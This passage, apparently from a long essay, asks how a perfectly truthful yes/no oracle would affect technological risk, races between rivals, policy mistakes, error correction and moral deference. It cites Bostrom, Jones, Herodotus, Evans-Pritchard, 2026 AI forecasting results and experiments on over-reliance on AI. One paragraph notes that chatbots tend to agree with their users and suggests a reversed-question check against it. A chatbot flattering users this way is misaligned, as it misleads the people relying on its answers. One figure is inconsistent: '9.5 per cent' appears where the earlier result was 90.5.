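| Small harms that add up | Much more severe global warming | Each polluter still gains by polluting |

For the second danger, a bare "yes" has the advantage of revealing less than an explanation. Szilard could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the idea he wanted to suppress. With an oracle, he could have shown them only that the answer to "Would publishing this paper lead to more than a million deaths?" was "yes", which would have taught them very little about how to build a bomb. But they would still have known there was something to find, and Bostrom expects that some physicists banned from their field would work out the reason.

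A "no" can also mislead officials. An invention may cause no catastrophe only because a later government will ban it. Officials who decide that the ban is therefore unnecessary make the same mistake as the pauper who leaves his armour at home because he hears that he will survive the battle. They should ask whether the invention would cause a catastrophe without a ban.

### Putting protection first

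Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This could help even if people will eventually invent everything that is possible, because a vaccine is much more useful if it arrives before the disease. But it is hard to know which inventions are dangerous. Bostrom originally pictures inventions as balls drawn from an urn, with colours that show how harmful they are and that nobody can predict. He then suggests imagining that the balls also have textures that give some clue to their colour. The oracle's holder could ask directly whether an invention would be dangerous.

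Suppose a new weapon will arrive in 10 years and a defence against it in 15. In every year between the two, there is a 2 per cent chance of a disaster. An oracle that halves the time to an invention could have very different effects, depending on what the holder asks about:

| What the oracle speeds up | Weapon arrives | Defence arrives | Years without a defence | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
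| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 9.6% |
| Both | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 2.5 | 4.9% |
| Only the weapon | Year 5 | Year 15 | 10 | 18.3% |
| Only the defence | Year 10 | Year 7.5 | 0 | 0% |

Speeding both up reduces the danger in this example because it shortens the gap. Speeding both up would not reduce the danger if most of the danger came from the weapon's first test, or if people needed a fixed number of years to adapt to the weapon.

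Some weapons may have no adequate defence, however advanced technology becomes. Bostrom considers whether extremely effective policing could prevent their use. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's output if the price fell to about $140 a person per year. An oracle could replace these devices. Each morning, the police could ask whether anyone was preparing an attack that would kill more than a million people. If the answer was yes, they could find one of the attackers among eight billion people with 33 more questions. A ruler could use the same method to find plotters, so police use would need the same safeguards.

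### Whether rivals would ask and listen

Putting protection first is harder if several countries or firms are competing. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a post on LessWrong that AI systems that only answer questions would make it easier for competitors to agree on limits. The usual objection is that somebody will always build a system that acts, because it can do more and work faster. Byrnes replied that there will always be a temptation to build something more powerful and less safe, so people will have to agree to stop somewhere. He gave two reasons for stopping at question-answering:

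- A rule that an advanced AI system may do nothing except display its output on a screen is simple, and outside inspectors might be able to check it.
- Turning a system that only answers questions into one that acts freely would probably take more work than removing the restraints from a system that already acts.

Byrnes assumed somebody could build such a system and make it honest. He offered the argument with low confidence, and in 2022 he added a note saying the post had some errors and did not reflect his current thinking. Commenters objected that competition often rewards removing people from decisions, for example in high-speed trading and air combat. The rule also limits only what the machine does, so it would not stop people from using an answer to build a weapon, which is the danger Nielsen emphasises.

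The oracle would change the reasons for racing as well. Suppose countries A and B can each build a powerful new technology. There is a 1 per cent chance that it will cause a catastrophe that costs each country 1,000, no matter who builds it. Whoever gets it first gains 20 at the other's expense, and if both build it, they are equally likely to be first. The average results are:

| | B waits | B builds |
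|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 0, B 0 | A −30, B +10 |
| A builds | A +10, B −30 | A −10, B −10 |

A does better by building whether B builds or waits, and the same is true of B. So both build and lose 10 on average, although they would lose nothing if both waited.

Suppose both countries can ask an oracle whether the technology will cause the catastrophe if anyone builds it. If the answer is "yes", a country that built it would gain 20 but lose 1,000, so neither does. If the answer is "no", they race, but the race is harmless. Their average loss falls from 10 to zero without any agreement. An oracle that could report only the present chances would not reduce the loss, since its answers would just confirm that the risk was 1 per cent.

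A question that takes ten seconds and might save a country from destroying itself seems worth asking even in a race. But rivals could still have reasons to skip it or ignore the answer:

- The harm may fall mainly on other people. A government that wants a weapon for striking first already expects it to kill many people abroad.
- A rival may have no oracle, or may not trust its answers. If only A hears the "yes", B may go ahead and cause the catastrophe anyway.
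- Stopping may be expensive. The question takes seconds, but defining the danger may take weeks and redesigning the product may take years.
- Like the transport minister with the unsafe bridge, a firm may prefer not to know.

Scientists' past responses to danger have been mixed. Oppenheimer ordered his calculations in the middle of a war, when an accident would have killed him too. But many of the scientists who had justified building the bomb because Germany might get it first kept working on it after Germany's defeat. Nielsen gives a more encouraging example from 2024, when scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, and immune systems might not recognise them. Many of the scientists had been doing related research and publicly gave it up. They stopped without being certain of the danger, but they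 had much less to lose by stopping than a government at war.

### How careful the holder has to be

A simple calculation shows how much care a faster pace requires. Suppose a society makes 100 inventions in a period and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying it. If the risks are independent, its chance of surviving the period is 0.999^100, or 90.5 per cent. In general, with n inventions and a risk of r each,

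> Chance of survival = (1 − r)ⁿ

An oracle that speeds up invention tenfold raises n to 1,000. If every inventor asked the right safety question and obeyed the answer, r would fall to zero. But suppose they do so for only some inventions, and the rest are as risky as before:

| Inventions in the period | Share with a safety check | Average risk per invention | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
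| 100 | None | 0.1% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | None | 0.1% | 36.8% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 0.02% | 81.9% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.01% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.005% | 95.1% |

Checking four inventions out of five cuts the average risk per invention fivefold, but the society is still less safe than it was without the oracle. Its chance of surviving the period improves only if the risk per invention falls by a larger factor than the pace of invention rises. Inventors must therefore check more than nine inventions out of ten if the pace rises tenfold, but only more than half if it doubles.

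The 9.5 per cent figure also assumes that the inventions' risks are independent. If one hidden fact about nature made either all 100 inventions fatal or none of them, the risk for the whole period would be 0.1 per cent. The unchecked inventions may also be more dangerous than average, because the people most likely to skip the question are those who expect a "yes".

### If the number of possible inventions is fixed

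This calculation compares equal periods of time, which may be unfair to the faster society. Suppose there are only 1,000 inventions to make. A society that makes 100 per period will take ten periods to finish, and a society with an oracle that makes 1,000 per period will take one. Without safety checks, each society has a 36.8 per cent chance of surviving all the inventions, but the faster one faces the dangers sooner.

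From this point of view, any safety check helps. The society that checked 80 per cent of its inventions looked worse over one period, but the checks raise its chance of surviving all 1,000 inventions from 36.8 to 81.9 per cent.

Going slowly still helps if people use the time to prepare. If better institutions reduced the risk of each new invention by 20 per cent from one period to the next, the slow society's chance of surviving all ten periods would rise to about 64 per cent. A society that rushed through everything in one period would then have a better chance only if its oracle cut the risk by a factor of more than 2.2. Nielsen doubts that institutions can adapt if a new technology arrives suddenly. He notes that Admiral William Leahy, one of America's most senior officers and a self-described expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

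Existing dangers also count against going slowly. Goff (2025) explains the difference between a state risk, which lasts as long as a society stays at a given level of technology, and a transition risk, which comes from inventing something new and then disappears. Nuclear arsenals are a state risk. If they had a 0.5 per cent chance of destroying civilisation each year until some invention made them harmless, civilisation would have a 61 per cent chance of surviving a 100-year wait for that invention and a 95 per cent chance of surviving a ten-year wait.

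*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives two reasons why faster progress across all fields can make a catastrophe less likely in the long run. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology, and it makes people richer sooner, so they are willing to sacrifice more for safety. The 2025 version concludes that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good reply to Nesov, whose argument is strongest if stopping progress is safe.

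The model has an important exception. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that doing dangerous experiments earlier doesn't change their total risk, but that faster growth increases it if doubling the rate of experiments more than doubles the danger. For example, ten experiments in one year might be more than ten times as dangerous as one, because the same few inspectors would have to supervise them all. An oracle that produced a century of discoveries in a decade could easily have this effect.

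Competition is another difficulty. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* presents an earlier model by Aschenbrenner. A comment under it quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who objects that the model treats safety policy as a decision the whole world makes together by weighing consumption against danger. Countries A and B in the race above made no such decision, and being richer would not have stopped them.

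### How much danger extra income is worth

Even a society that could make decisions collectively would have to choose how much risk to accept for the benefits. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines this choice for AI, but its model would apply to anything that brought rapid growth and a risk of extinction. Charles Jones supposes that running the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending humanity. He says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off.

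Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption. A 1 per cent risk therefore costs each person the equivalent of 6 per cent of consumption. This is less than the 10 per cent gain, so the society should continue. At a risk of 2 per cent, the cost rises to 12 per cent, which exceeds the gain, so the society should stop at once.

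As people become richer, another year of life becomes worth more to them compared with another increase in consumption. At a 1 per cent risk, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion:

| Coefficient | Years of rapid growth | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
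|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times as high | 2% |

With a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, so becoming 55 times richer is worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2 or more, consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a limit, and even infinite wealth would not justify a large risk. Poor people have more to gain from extra consumption, so Jones expects them to accept more risk than the rich.

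In Jones's model, using the oracle to make each year safer can make extinction more likely overall. Suppose safety questions halve the yearly risk to 0.5 per cent. By Jones's formulas, a society with a coefficient of 1 should then continue for 140 years instead of 40, and its total risk rises from 33 to 50 per cent. With a coefficient of 2, it should continue for 11 years instead of 4.5, and its total risk rises from about 4 to 5 per cent. The total rises in both cases because the society continues for more than twice as long, which outweighs the halving of the yearly risk. A reader who finds this absurd has a reason to reject either the coefficient of 1 or the idea of trading consumption against extinction in this way.

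Jones finds that even people with a high coefficient would accept more risk if the new technology also helped people live longer, because they would be risking years of life to gain years of life. Suppose everyone has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 100 more years of life. If an oracle could help doctors halve that chance, the average would rise to 200 years. Someone who counted only the years that people now alive can expect would accept almost a 50 per cent chance of immediate extinction for that gain. Someone who also counted future generations would accept much less, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living, and most of them would gain nothing from the medical advance arriving early.

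## How trusted answers mislead

These calculations assume that whoever asks a safety question draws the right conclusion from the answer. People can draw the wrong conclusion even from a true answer. They can also trust a source too much when it is only nearly always right, and no source so far has been better than that.

### Croesus at Delphi

The Greek historian Herodotus tells the best-known story of a true answer that misled someone. In the sixth century BC, Croesus ruled Lydia, a rich kingdom in what is now western Turkey, and worried about the growing power of Persia. He wanted to ask an oracle for advice about going to war, but first he tested seven oracles. He told his messengers to wait until the hundredth day after they left Sardis, his capital, and then ask what he was doing. That day, he boiled a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid.

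In the translation on Perseids, an online collection of classical texts, the priestess at Delphi replies that she smells tortoise boiling with lamb, with bronze below and above. This reply convinced Croesus. He also believed the oracle of Amphiaraus, although Herodotus could not find out what it had answered. Croesus then sacrificed 3,000 animals to win the favour of the god at Delphi.

Next he asked whether he should go to war with Persia. Both oracles replied that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, the Persians captured Sardis, and the empire he destroyed was his own. When he complained, Delphi told him he should have asked which empire the god meant. Herodotus wrote more than a century after these events, so much of the story may be legend, but people do act on ambiguous answers without checking what they mean.

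A yes-or-no oracle could have misled Croesus in the same way by truthfully answering "yes" to "If I attack Persia, will a great empire fall?" Suppose he had put the chance of destroying Persia at 45 per cent, of losing Lydia at 45 per cent and of neither at 10 per cent. The "yes" rules out the last possibility and leaves the other two equally likely. His chance of victory has risen only from 45 to 50 per cent, but he acts as if victory were certain. Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that people revise their probabilities correctly.

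Croesus's test was a good test of whether Delphi knew hidden facts, since hardly anyone would guess that he was boiling tortoise and lamb. But that answer had only one sensible reading, so he couldn't learn from the test how well he would interpret an ambiguous one.

People also read reasons into answers that contain none. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel invited students to discuss a personal problem with a supposed counsellor who would answer only "yes" or "no". Garfinkel had taken the answers from a table of random numbers. *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers* quotes a Jewish student who asked whether he should go on dating a girl who wasn't Jewish, although his family disapproved. On hearing "no", he reasoned that his father might fear the disagreement would get worse, or that an outsider might see things he himself could not.

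A head of government could make a similar mistake with a perfect oracle. If she asks whether her labour market reform will succeed and the oracle correctly answers "no", she may pick a fight with the unions because she assumes they will block it, even though the oracle didn't say why the reform would fail.

### A recession nobody asked about

Suppose a minister plans a steep tax on fossil fuels. She asks, "If we introduce this tax, will our annual emissions be 30 per cent lower in five years than they are today?" The oracle truthfully answers "yes". She expects firms to switch to cleaner energy, but many of them close instead. A country's emissions equal its output multiplied by its emissions per unit of output, so the same cut can come about in very different ways:

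| | Output | Emissions per unit of output | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the minister expects | No change | −30% | −30% |
| What happens | −12.5% | −20% | −30% |

Her mistake is to treat the "yes" as good news about the tax as a whole. Suppose her advisers had given her these estimates:

| Result of the tax | Value (€ billion) | Probability before asking | Probability after "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
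| Cleaner energy, emissions fall by 30% | +10 | 20% | 50% |
| Recession, emissions fall by 30% | −30 | 20% | 50% |
| Little change | 0 | 60% | 0% |

The "yes" raises the probability of a recession from 20 to 50 per cent, because a recession is one of the two ways to get such a large cut. The expected value of the tax falls from −4 billion euros to −10 billion. A minister who reasons correctly therefore drops the tax whether or not she asks the oracle. If she forgets that a recession could cause the cut, she introduces the tax whenever the oracle answers "yes", which happens in 40 per cent of cases, and loses 0.4 × 10 = 4 billion euros on average. She would have done better to follow her advisers without consulting the oracle.

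### Lists of follow-up questions

The minister could protect herself with a fixed list of questions to ask about every policy, as pilots go through a checklist before take-off. Compared with what would happen without the policy:

1. Will national income be more than 2 per cent lower in any of the next five years?
2. Will unemployment be more than one percentage point higher in any of those years?
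3. Will the poorest tenth of households lose more than 2 per cent of their income?
4. Will more than 1,000 extra people die within five years?
5. Will emissions abroad rise by more than half as much as ours fall?
6. Will the main benefit disappear within ten years?

These questions take one minute, and the first would have revealed the recession. The minister doesn't need to suspect a recession, because she asks the questions on the list regardless. Her officials can add a question whenever a policy goes wrong in a new way.

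However, policies and markets keep producing new kinds of harm. In September 2021, high gas prices led two British fertiliser plants to stop production. The plants also supplied about 60 per cent of the country's commercial carbon dioxide, which slaughterhouses use to stun pigs and food companies use in packaging. A minister planning a tax on gas would probably not have thought to ask whether the tax would leave the country short of carbon dioxide.

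A policy can always do some kind of harm that a finite list of harms leaves out. Some harms on the list will also fall just below its thresholds. For example, a tax that killed 900 people, raised unemployment by 0.9 points and took 1.9 per cent of the poorest households' income would pass questions 2, 3 and 4, though few ministers would want it.

Stephens-Davidowitz's broader question is whether any argument would convince the holder that the plan is a really bad idea. It would catch the carbon dioxide shortage if the minister cared enough about it, but it would miss harms that bother only other people. Even if the argument had to be true, the answer might be "yes" because of a moving but unrepresentative fact, such as one popular bakery going bankrupt. The question therefore works best alongside the list, which other people can help write.

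### A source that is right 99 per cent of the time

Sources that sometimes make mistakes also cause problems when a plan relies on many of their answers, because each answer adds a chance of error. Suppose a source answers 99 per cent of questions correctly and its errors are independent. If a government bases a plan on 100 of the source's answers, the chance that all are correct is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

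Extracting a text requires much greater accuracy. Spelling out a 1,000-character plan takes 8,000 answers. If each answer has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that they all are is 0.999^8000, or about 0.03 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of an error-free text, the holder would need a source that made only about one error in 800,000 answers.

On average, eight of the 8,000 answers will be wrong. Each question depends on the digits already found, so one error can ruin all the digits after it. In the labour market example, no bill beginning with 00 was acceptable to the coalition. If the source had wrongly said that one was, the head of government would next have asked about 000 and then 0010, received a correct "no" each time, and written down 0011. That bill contains the training scheme and higher benefits, and it breaks two of the coalition's four conditions. In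 a long text, the digits after such an error would all be ones, which is at least easy to notice.

Questions about rare events are risky for another reason. Suppose a transport ministry asks whether each of 100,000 bridges will fail within a year, and 100 of them will. The source is right about 99 per cent of the bridges that will fail and 99 per cent of those that won't:

| | Source says "yes" | Source says "no" | Total |
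|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge will fail | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Bridge will not fail | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 "yes" answers (9 per cent) are correct. If the ministry treated the source as infallible, it would close 999 sound bridges. A "no" is much safer to rely on, because only one of almost 99,000 is wrong. Overall accuracy can be a very poor guide to how useful such a source is. A source that answered "no" for every bridge would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but would never identify an unsound one.

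A nearly perfect source is also hard to tell from a perfect one. The sceptic needed 66 correct answers to reach even odds between a perfect source and one that is right 90 per cent of the time. If the alternative were right 99.9 per cent of the time, the sceptic would need about 6,900.

### Correcting false answers with more questions

A holder who knows that some answers may be false can often correct them. Even a source that always lies can be useful. In *Games With Oracles That Lie*, Regan (2015) discusses a puzzle about a fork where one road leads to Wonderland and the other to death. A man there either always tells the truth or always lies, and a traveller may ask him one question. The traveller should ask, "If I were to ask you whether the left road leads to Wonderland, would you say yes?"

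If the left road is the right one, a truthful man says "yes". A liar would answer "no" to the direct question, so he lies about that and also says "yes". This trick fails if an otherwise truthful man may lie once, because the traveller can't tell whether this answer is the lie.

Mathematicians study occasional lies in Rényi–Ulam games. One player thinks of a number from one to a million, and the other tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. The first player may lie a limited number of times. Twenty questions are enough if no lies are allowed. If one lie is allowed, the questioner can ask each question twice, and a third time when two answers first disagree, which takes at most 41 questions.

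The best strategy needs only 25. To see why fewer cannot be enough, suppose the questioner asks q questions. Each number can produce q + 1 different sequences of answers, one with no lie and one for a lie in each of the q places. Two numbers must never produce the same sequence, or the questioner could not tell them apart. So the game needs a million × (q + 1) sequences, but only 2^q exist:

| Questions | Sequences needed | Sequences that exist |
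|---|---|---|
| 24 | 25 million | 16.8 million |
| 25 | 26 million | 33.6 million |

The mathematician Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that 25 questions really are enough. If two answers may be false, the number rises to 29.

A smaller example shows how extra questions can correct a lie. Suppose the head of government wants to know which of the 16 versions of her labour market bill a coalition partner secretly prefers. She asks about each of the four digits and then asks three more questions:

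- Check A: Is the number of ones among the first, second and fourth digits odd?
- Check B: Is the number of ones among the first, third and fourth digits odd?
- Check C: Is the number of ones among the second, third and fourth digits odd?

If the partner prefers 0110, the correct answers to the checks are "yes", "yes" and "no". Suppose the source gives one false answer, about the third digit, so she writes down 0100. This agrees with check A but disagrees with B and C. Only the third digit appears in both B and C but not in A, so she knows to change it. A false answer about any other digit would produce disagreement with a different combination of checks, and a false answer to a check would produce disagreement with that check alone. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published this method in 1950, and computers use similar methods to correct memory errors.

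Extra questions can also protect the 1,000-character plan from errors. If the holder asks every question three times and takes the majority answer, the chance of an intact text rises from 0.03 per cent to about 98 per cent. This takes 24,000 questions, though Shannon's theory implies that a more efficient scheme could, in principle, need little more than 8,100.

### Mistakes that repetition cannot correct

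These methods work only if false answers are few or independent of one another. Suppose the source has bad information indicating that the coalition partner prefers 0010. Its answers to all seven questions will then fit 0010, so the checks will find no contradiction and miss the mistake.

The ministry's bridges present the same problem. If the 999 false alarms were random, the ministry could ask again about all 1,098 suspect bridges. It would get a second "yes" for roughly 98 that will fail and only 10 that won't, so a double "yes" would be right about 91 per cent of the time. But if the false alarms came from a wrong figure for the strength of one kind of steel, the source would give the same wrong answer about those 999 sound bridges every time. The ministry would have to send an engineer, or consult a source that didn't rely on the same figure.

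The Azande of central Africa had a way of detecting one kind of systematic error, which the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). A questioner asked a poison called benge a yes-or-no question while an operator fed the poison to a chicken. According to the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, the poison came from a creeper's root and resembled strychnine, and the Azande considered this oracle the highest authority.

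In one of Evans-Pritchard's examples, the questioner tells the poison to kill the chicken if a certain man has committed adultery and to spare it if he has not. The chicken dies. The questioner then reverses the test on a second chicken, telling the poison to spare it if the first verdict was true. If the second chicken lives, the man is guilty. If it also dies, the results contradict each other and there is no verdict.

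Suppose a batch of poison is so strong that it kills 90 per cent of chickens whatever the question. If the questioner repeated the same test, the two results would agree 82 per cent of the time, nearly always on "guilty". With the reversal, they agree only 18 per cent of the time, so he has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong. The same precaution helps with a chatbot that tends to agree with its user. Someone can ask whether a reform will lower unemployment and then, in a separate conversation, whether it will fail to. If the chatbot answers "yes" both times, neither answer is good evidence about the reform.

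The reversed test cannot show that a verdict is true. If a poison killed half of all chickens at random, the two results would still agree half the time. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Azande explained contradictions by a broken taboo, witchcraft or bad poison, so failures did not shake their faith in the oracle. Appealing to a higher court was no better as a check. *Spiders In and Out of Court, or, 'The Long Legs of the Law'*, an article about divination, describes the king's oracle, which decided final appeals, as no different in kind from the others. It could settle a dispute, but there was no reason to expect it to be right more often.

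### The best forecasters in late 2026

A modern government would be more likely to consult professional forecasters or an AI system. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants competed on the forecasting website, answering questions such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict the development of data centres. AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours. The cup is a limited test, because its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world and its questions look only about four months ahead.

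Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in the spring of 2026 (−2.51 on that season's 63 yes-or-no questions). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26 for the summer. The spring and summer gaps could each easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals beat every AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

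Researchers dispute whether AI systems have caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up on the institute's own test. The comparison used human forecasts from 2024, and the institute acknowledged that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters had worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally improve their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is reasonable.

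Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, and the AI systems could see the market's price. Good Judgment points out that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw, so it may have done little more than copy them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, concludes that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or machine, had demonstrably beaten the market price.

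Even the best forecasters are far less accurate than an oracle would be. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes a scale on which always giving 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. On questions from prediction markets in April 2026, superforecasters scored 80.3 and the best AI system 75.8. Forecasters give probabilities, so these scores are not the share of answers that were right.

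A good record on ordinary questions may also give executives too much confidence in answers about their own policies. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, says that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans at traditional forecasting questions. But in a test about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a cut in police funding would affect crime. In November, experts thought the systems had improved on conditional questions but were still worse than top superforecasters. An executive who has seen a system correctly predict ten elections has little evidence about how well it can compare two tax plans.

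### Experiments on over-reliance

Many people consult ordinary chatbots, which may be less reliable than specialised forecasting systems. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to judge 719 hypotheses from business research. A small model from 2025 judged 80 per cent of them correctly. Guessing would get half right, so Cicek and colleagues put its accuracy at only 60 per cent after adjusting for chance. They also judged its answers too inconsistent for critical tasks.

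Executives in a 2025 experiment trusted a chatbot more than it deserved. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, summarises the study, which appeared in *Harvard Business Review*. About 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of the share price of Nvidia, a company that makes AI chips, and privately forecast the price one month later. The researchers then divided them at random. Some discussed the forecast in small groups, while the others consulted ChatGPT and were not allowed to talk to their peers. Everyone then made a second forecast:

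| | Discussed with peers | Consulted ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | −$2.20 | +$5.11 |
| Accuracy after consulting | Better than before | Worse than before |
| Forecasts with decimals | Less common | More common |

The researchers treated decimals in a forecast as a sign of overconfidence. They suggest that ChatGPT's detailed, confident replies impressed the executives, and that it probably extrapolated from the past rise in Nvidia's share price. The version used in the study had no live market data.

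The result on accuracy is weaker than it looks, because everyone forecast the same share price over the same month. If Nvidia's price had risen sharply, the same advice might have made these executives more accurate instead of less. The result on confidence doesn't depend on what the price did.

Other experiments used tasks whose answers the researchers already knew. In one that Harvard Business School describes, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 management consultants and designed one business problem that the AI model GPT-4 would tend to get wrong. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those with it. On other tasks that suited the model, the consultants with AI worked faster and produced better results, so they had good reason to trust it until they reached this problem.

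Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong answers. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

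People may also stop watching for problems themselves. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored the instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, those students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same events without the aid.

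It can be sensible not to check a reliable source when an error would cost little. Suppose a check costs 50 euros of staff time and always catches a wrong answer. If the source is right 99.9 per cent of the time and an error would cost 10,000 euros, the check saves only 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 euros on average, which is less than it costs. If an error would cost a million euros, the same check saves 1,000 euros on average. Executives who skip it because the source is nearly always right will be 950 euros worse off, on average, for each decision of this size.

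## What is lost when answers come without reasons

If a source is always right, it isn't worth paying even 50 euros to check its answers. Someone who uses it can defer to it, which means adopting an answer because the source gave it, without weighing the reasons herself. As long as she reads each answer correctly, she will never acquire a false belief this way. If she still loses something by deferring, it must be something other than accuracy.

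Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, sets out when complete deference is rational. He defers to his local weather forecaster, so if she gives rain a 60 per cent chance, he does too. He is relying on both her information and her judgement. He shouldn't copy her if she is drunk, or if he has been secretly seeding the clouds and she doesn't know about it. If he has been seeding the clouds, he should adopt the probability she would have if she knew:

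> P(H | the forecaster has probabilities P′) = P′(H | X)

Here H is rain and X is the information only he has. If she gives rain a 5 per cent chance but would raise it to 70 per cent on hearing about the cloud seeding, he should believe 70 per cent. The oracle's holder never needs this correction, because a correct answer to "Will it rain?" already accounts for the seeding.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable in practice. If a forecaster were confident that it would rain aubergines, he would conclude that she was crazy. He also thinks that even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because people cannot be certain that they have found one. Suppose someone is 99.9 per cent sure that her machine is a perfect oracle, and thinks that otherwise it is guessing. If it answers "yes" about an event she had given a 50 per cent chance, she should be 99.95 per cent sure that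 the event will happen. But if it answers "yes" about the aubergines, which she had given a one-in-a-billion chance, she should doubt the machine. A guessing machine would say "yes" half the time, so she should now think it about 500,000 times more likely that her machine is guessing than that it is perfect.

This argument is about what to believe, and the holder can follow it and go on thinking. She can accept that a bridge will stand and still work out why. Deference becomes harmful if she stops thinking because she already has the answer.

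### Knowing that a bridge will stand

*Moral Testimony* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2014) gives the example of someone who knows a physics formula without understanding why it contains one constant rather than another. Such understanding matters when circumstances change. Suppose the oracle answers "yes" to "Will this bridge hold up its own weight for 100 years?" An engineer who worked this out for herself knows that the most heavily loaded part bears 40 per cent of the stress that would break it. If she doubles every dimension for the next bridge, the weight grows eightfold but the area of steel carrying it grows only fourfold, so the stress doubles to 80 per cent. If she triples them, the stress reaches 120 per cent and the bridge collapses. A colleague who has only the "yes" can't tell from it whether either larger bridge would stand.

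Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes understanding why something is true as a set of six abilities. She is writing about morality, but the list also fits bridges. A person who understands can:

1. follow somebody else's explanation;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. draw the conclusion from the reason;
4. draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason;
5. give the right reason when she hears the conclusion;
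6. give the right reason for a similar conclusion.

The engineer used the fourth ability when she moved from one bridge to the next.

Her colleague can reply that he will ask about the next bridge too, which takes ten seconds. He could also ask whether a copy of a given size would stand, and keep halving the range of sizes until he finds that the limit is 2.5 times the original. For someone with permanent access to the oracle, understanding may save only a few questions. But he has to suspect that size matters before he can ask about it. If he assumes that a bigger copy of a sound bridge is also sound, he will build it without asking.

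The oracle's user could also extract an explanation one bit at a time, but he might not understand it. The computer proof of the Robbins conjecture contained every step, and mathematicians could check it, but they had to wait for a version that people could readily follow. Anyone who only needed the result could use it immediately. The delay mattered to mathematicians who wanted to know why the result was true, perhaps so they could prove something else.

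Experience in medicine suggests that this loss is often worth accepting. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and the pharmacologist John Vane explained how it works only in 1971. Withholding it from patients until then would have been a mistake. Vane's explanation was still valuable, because chemists used it to look for painkillers that damage the stomach less. A government with an oracle should use its answers at once and keep paying people to explain them, especially where an explanation would suggest new questions.

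### Asking whether something is wrong

The generous version of the thought experiment leaves values to the holder, but moral realists could let the oracle answer moral questions as well. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that is as reliable about right and wrong as a map app is about streets. Most people see nothing wrong with depending on the map. Howell, like many others, feels that there is something wrong with depending on the moral app, even if its answers are true. How wrong it seems depends on what the user is asking about:

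| What the user defers about | Example of a question | Howell's view |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Can this animal suffer? | Seems unproblematic |
| How her own values apply | Given how I weigh honesty against respect for my parents, should I lie to them about how they raised me? | Somewhat troubling |
| The values themselves | Is it bad to cause pain? | Most troubling |

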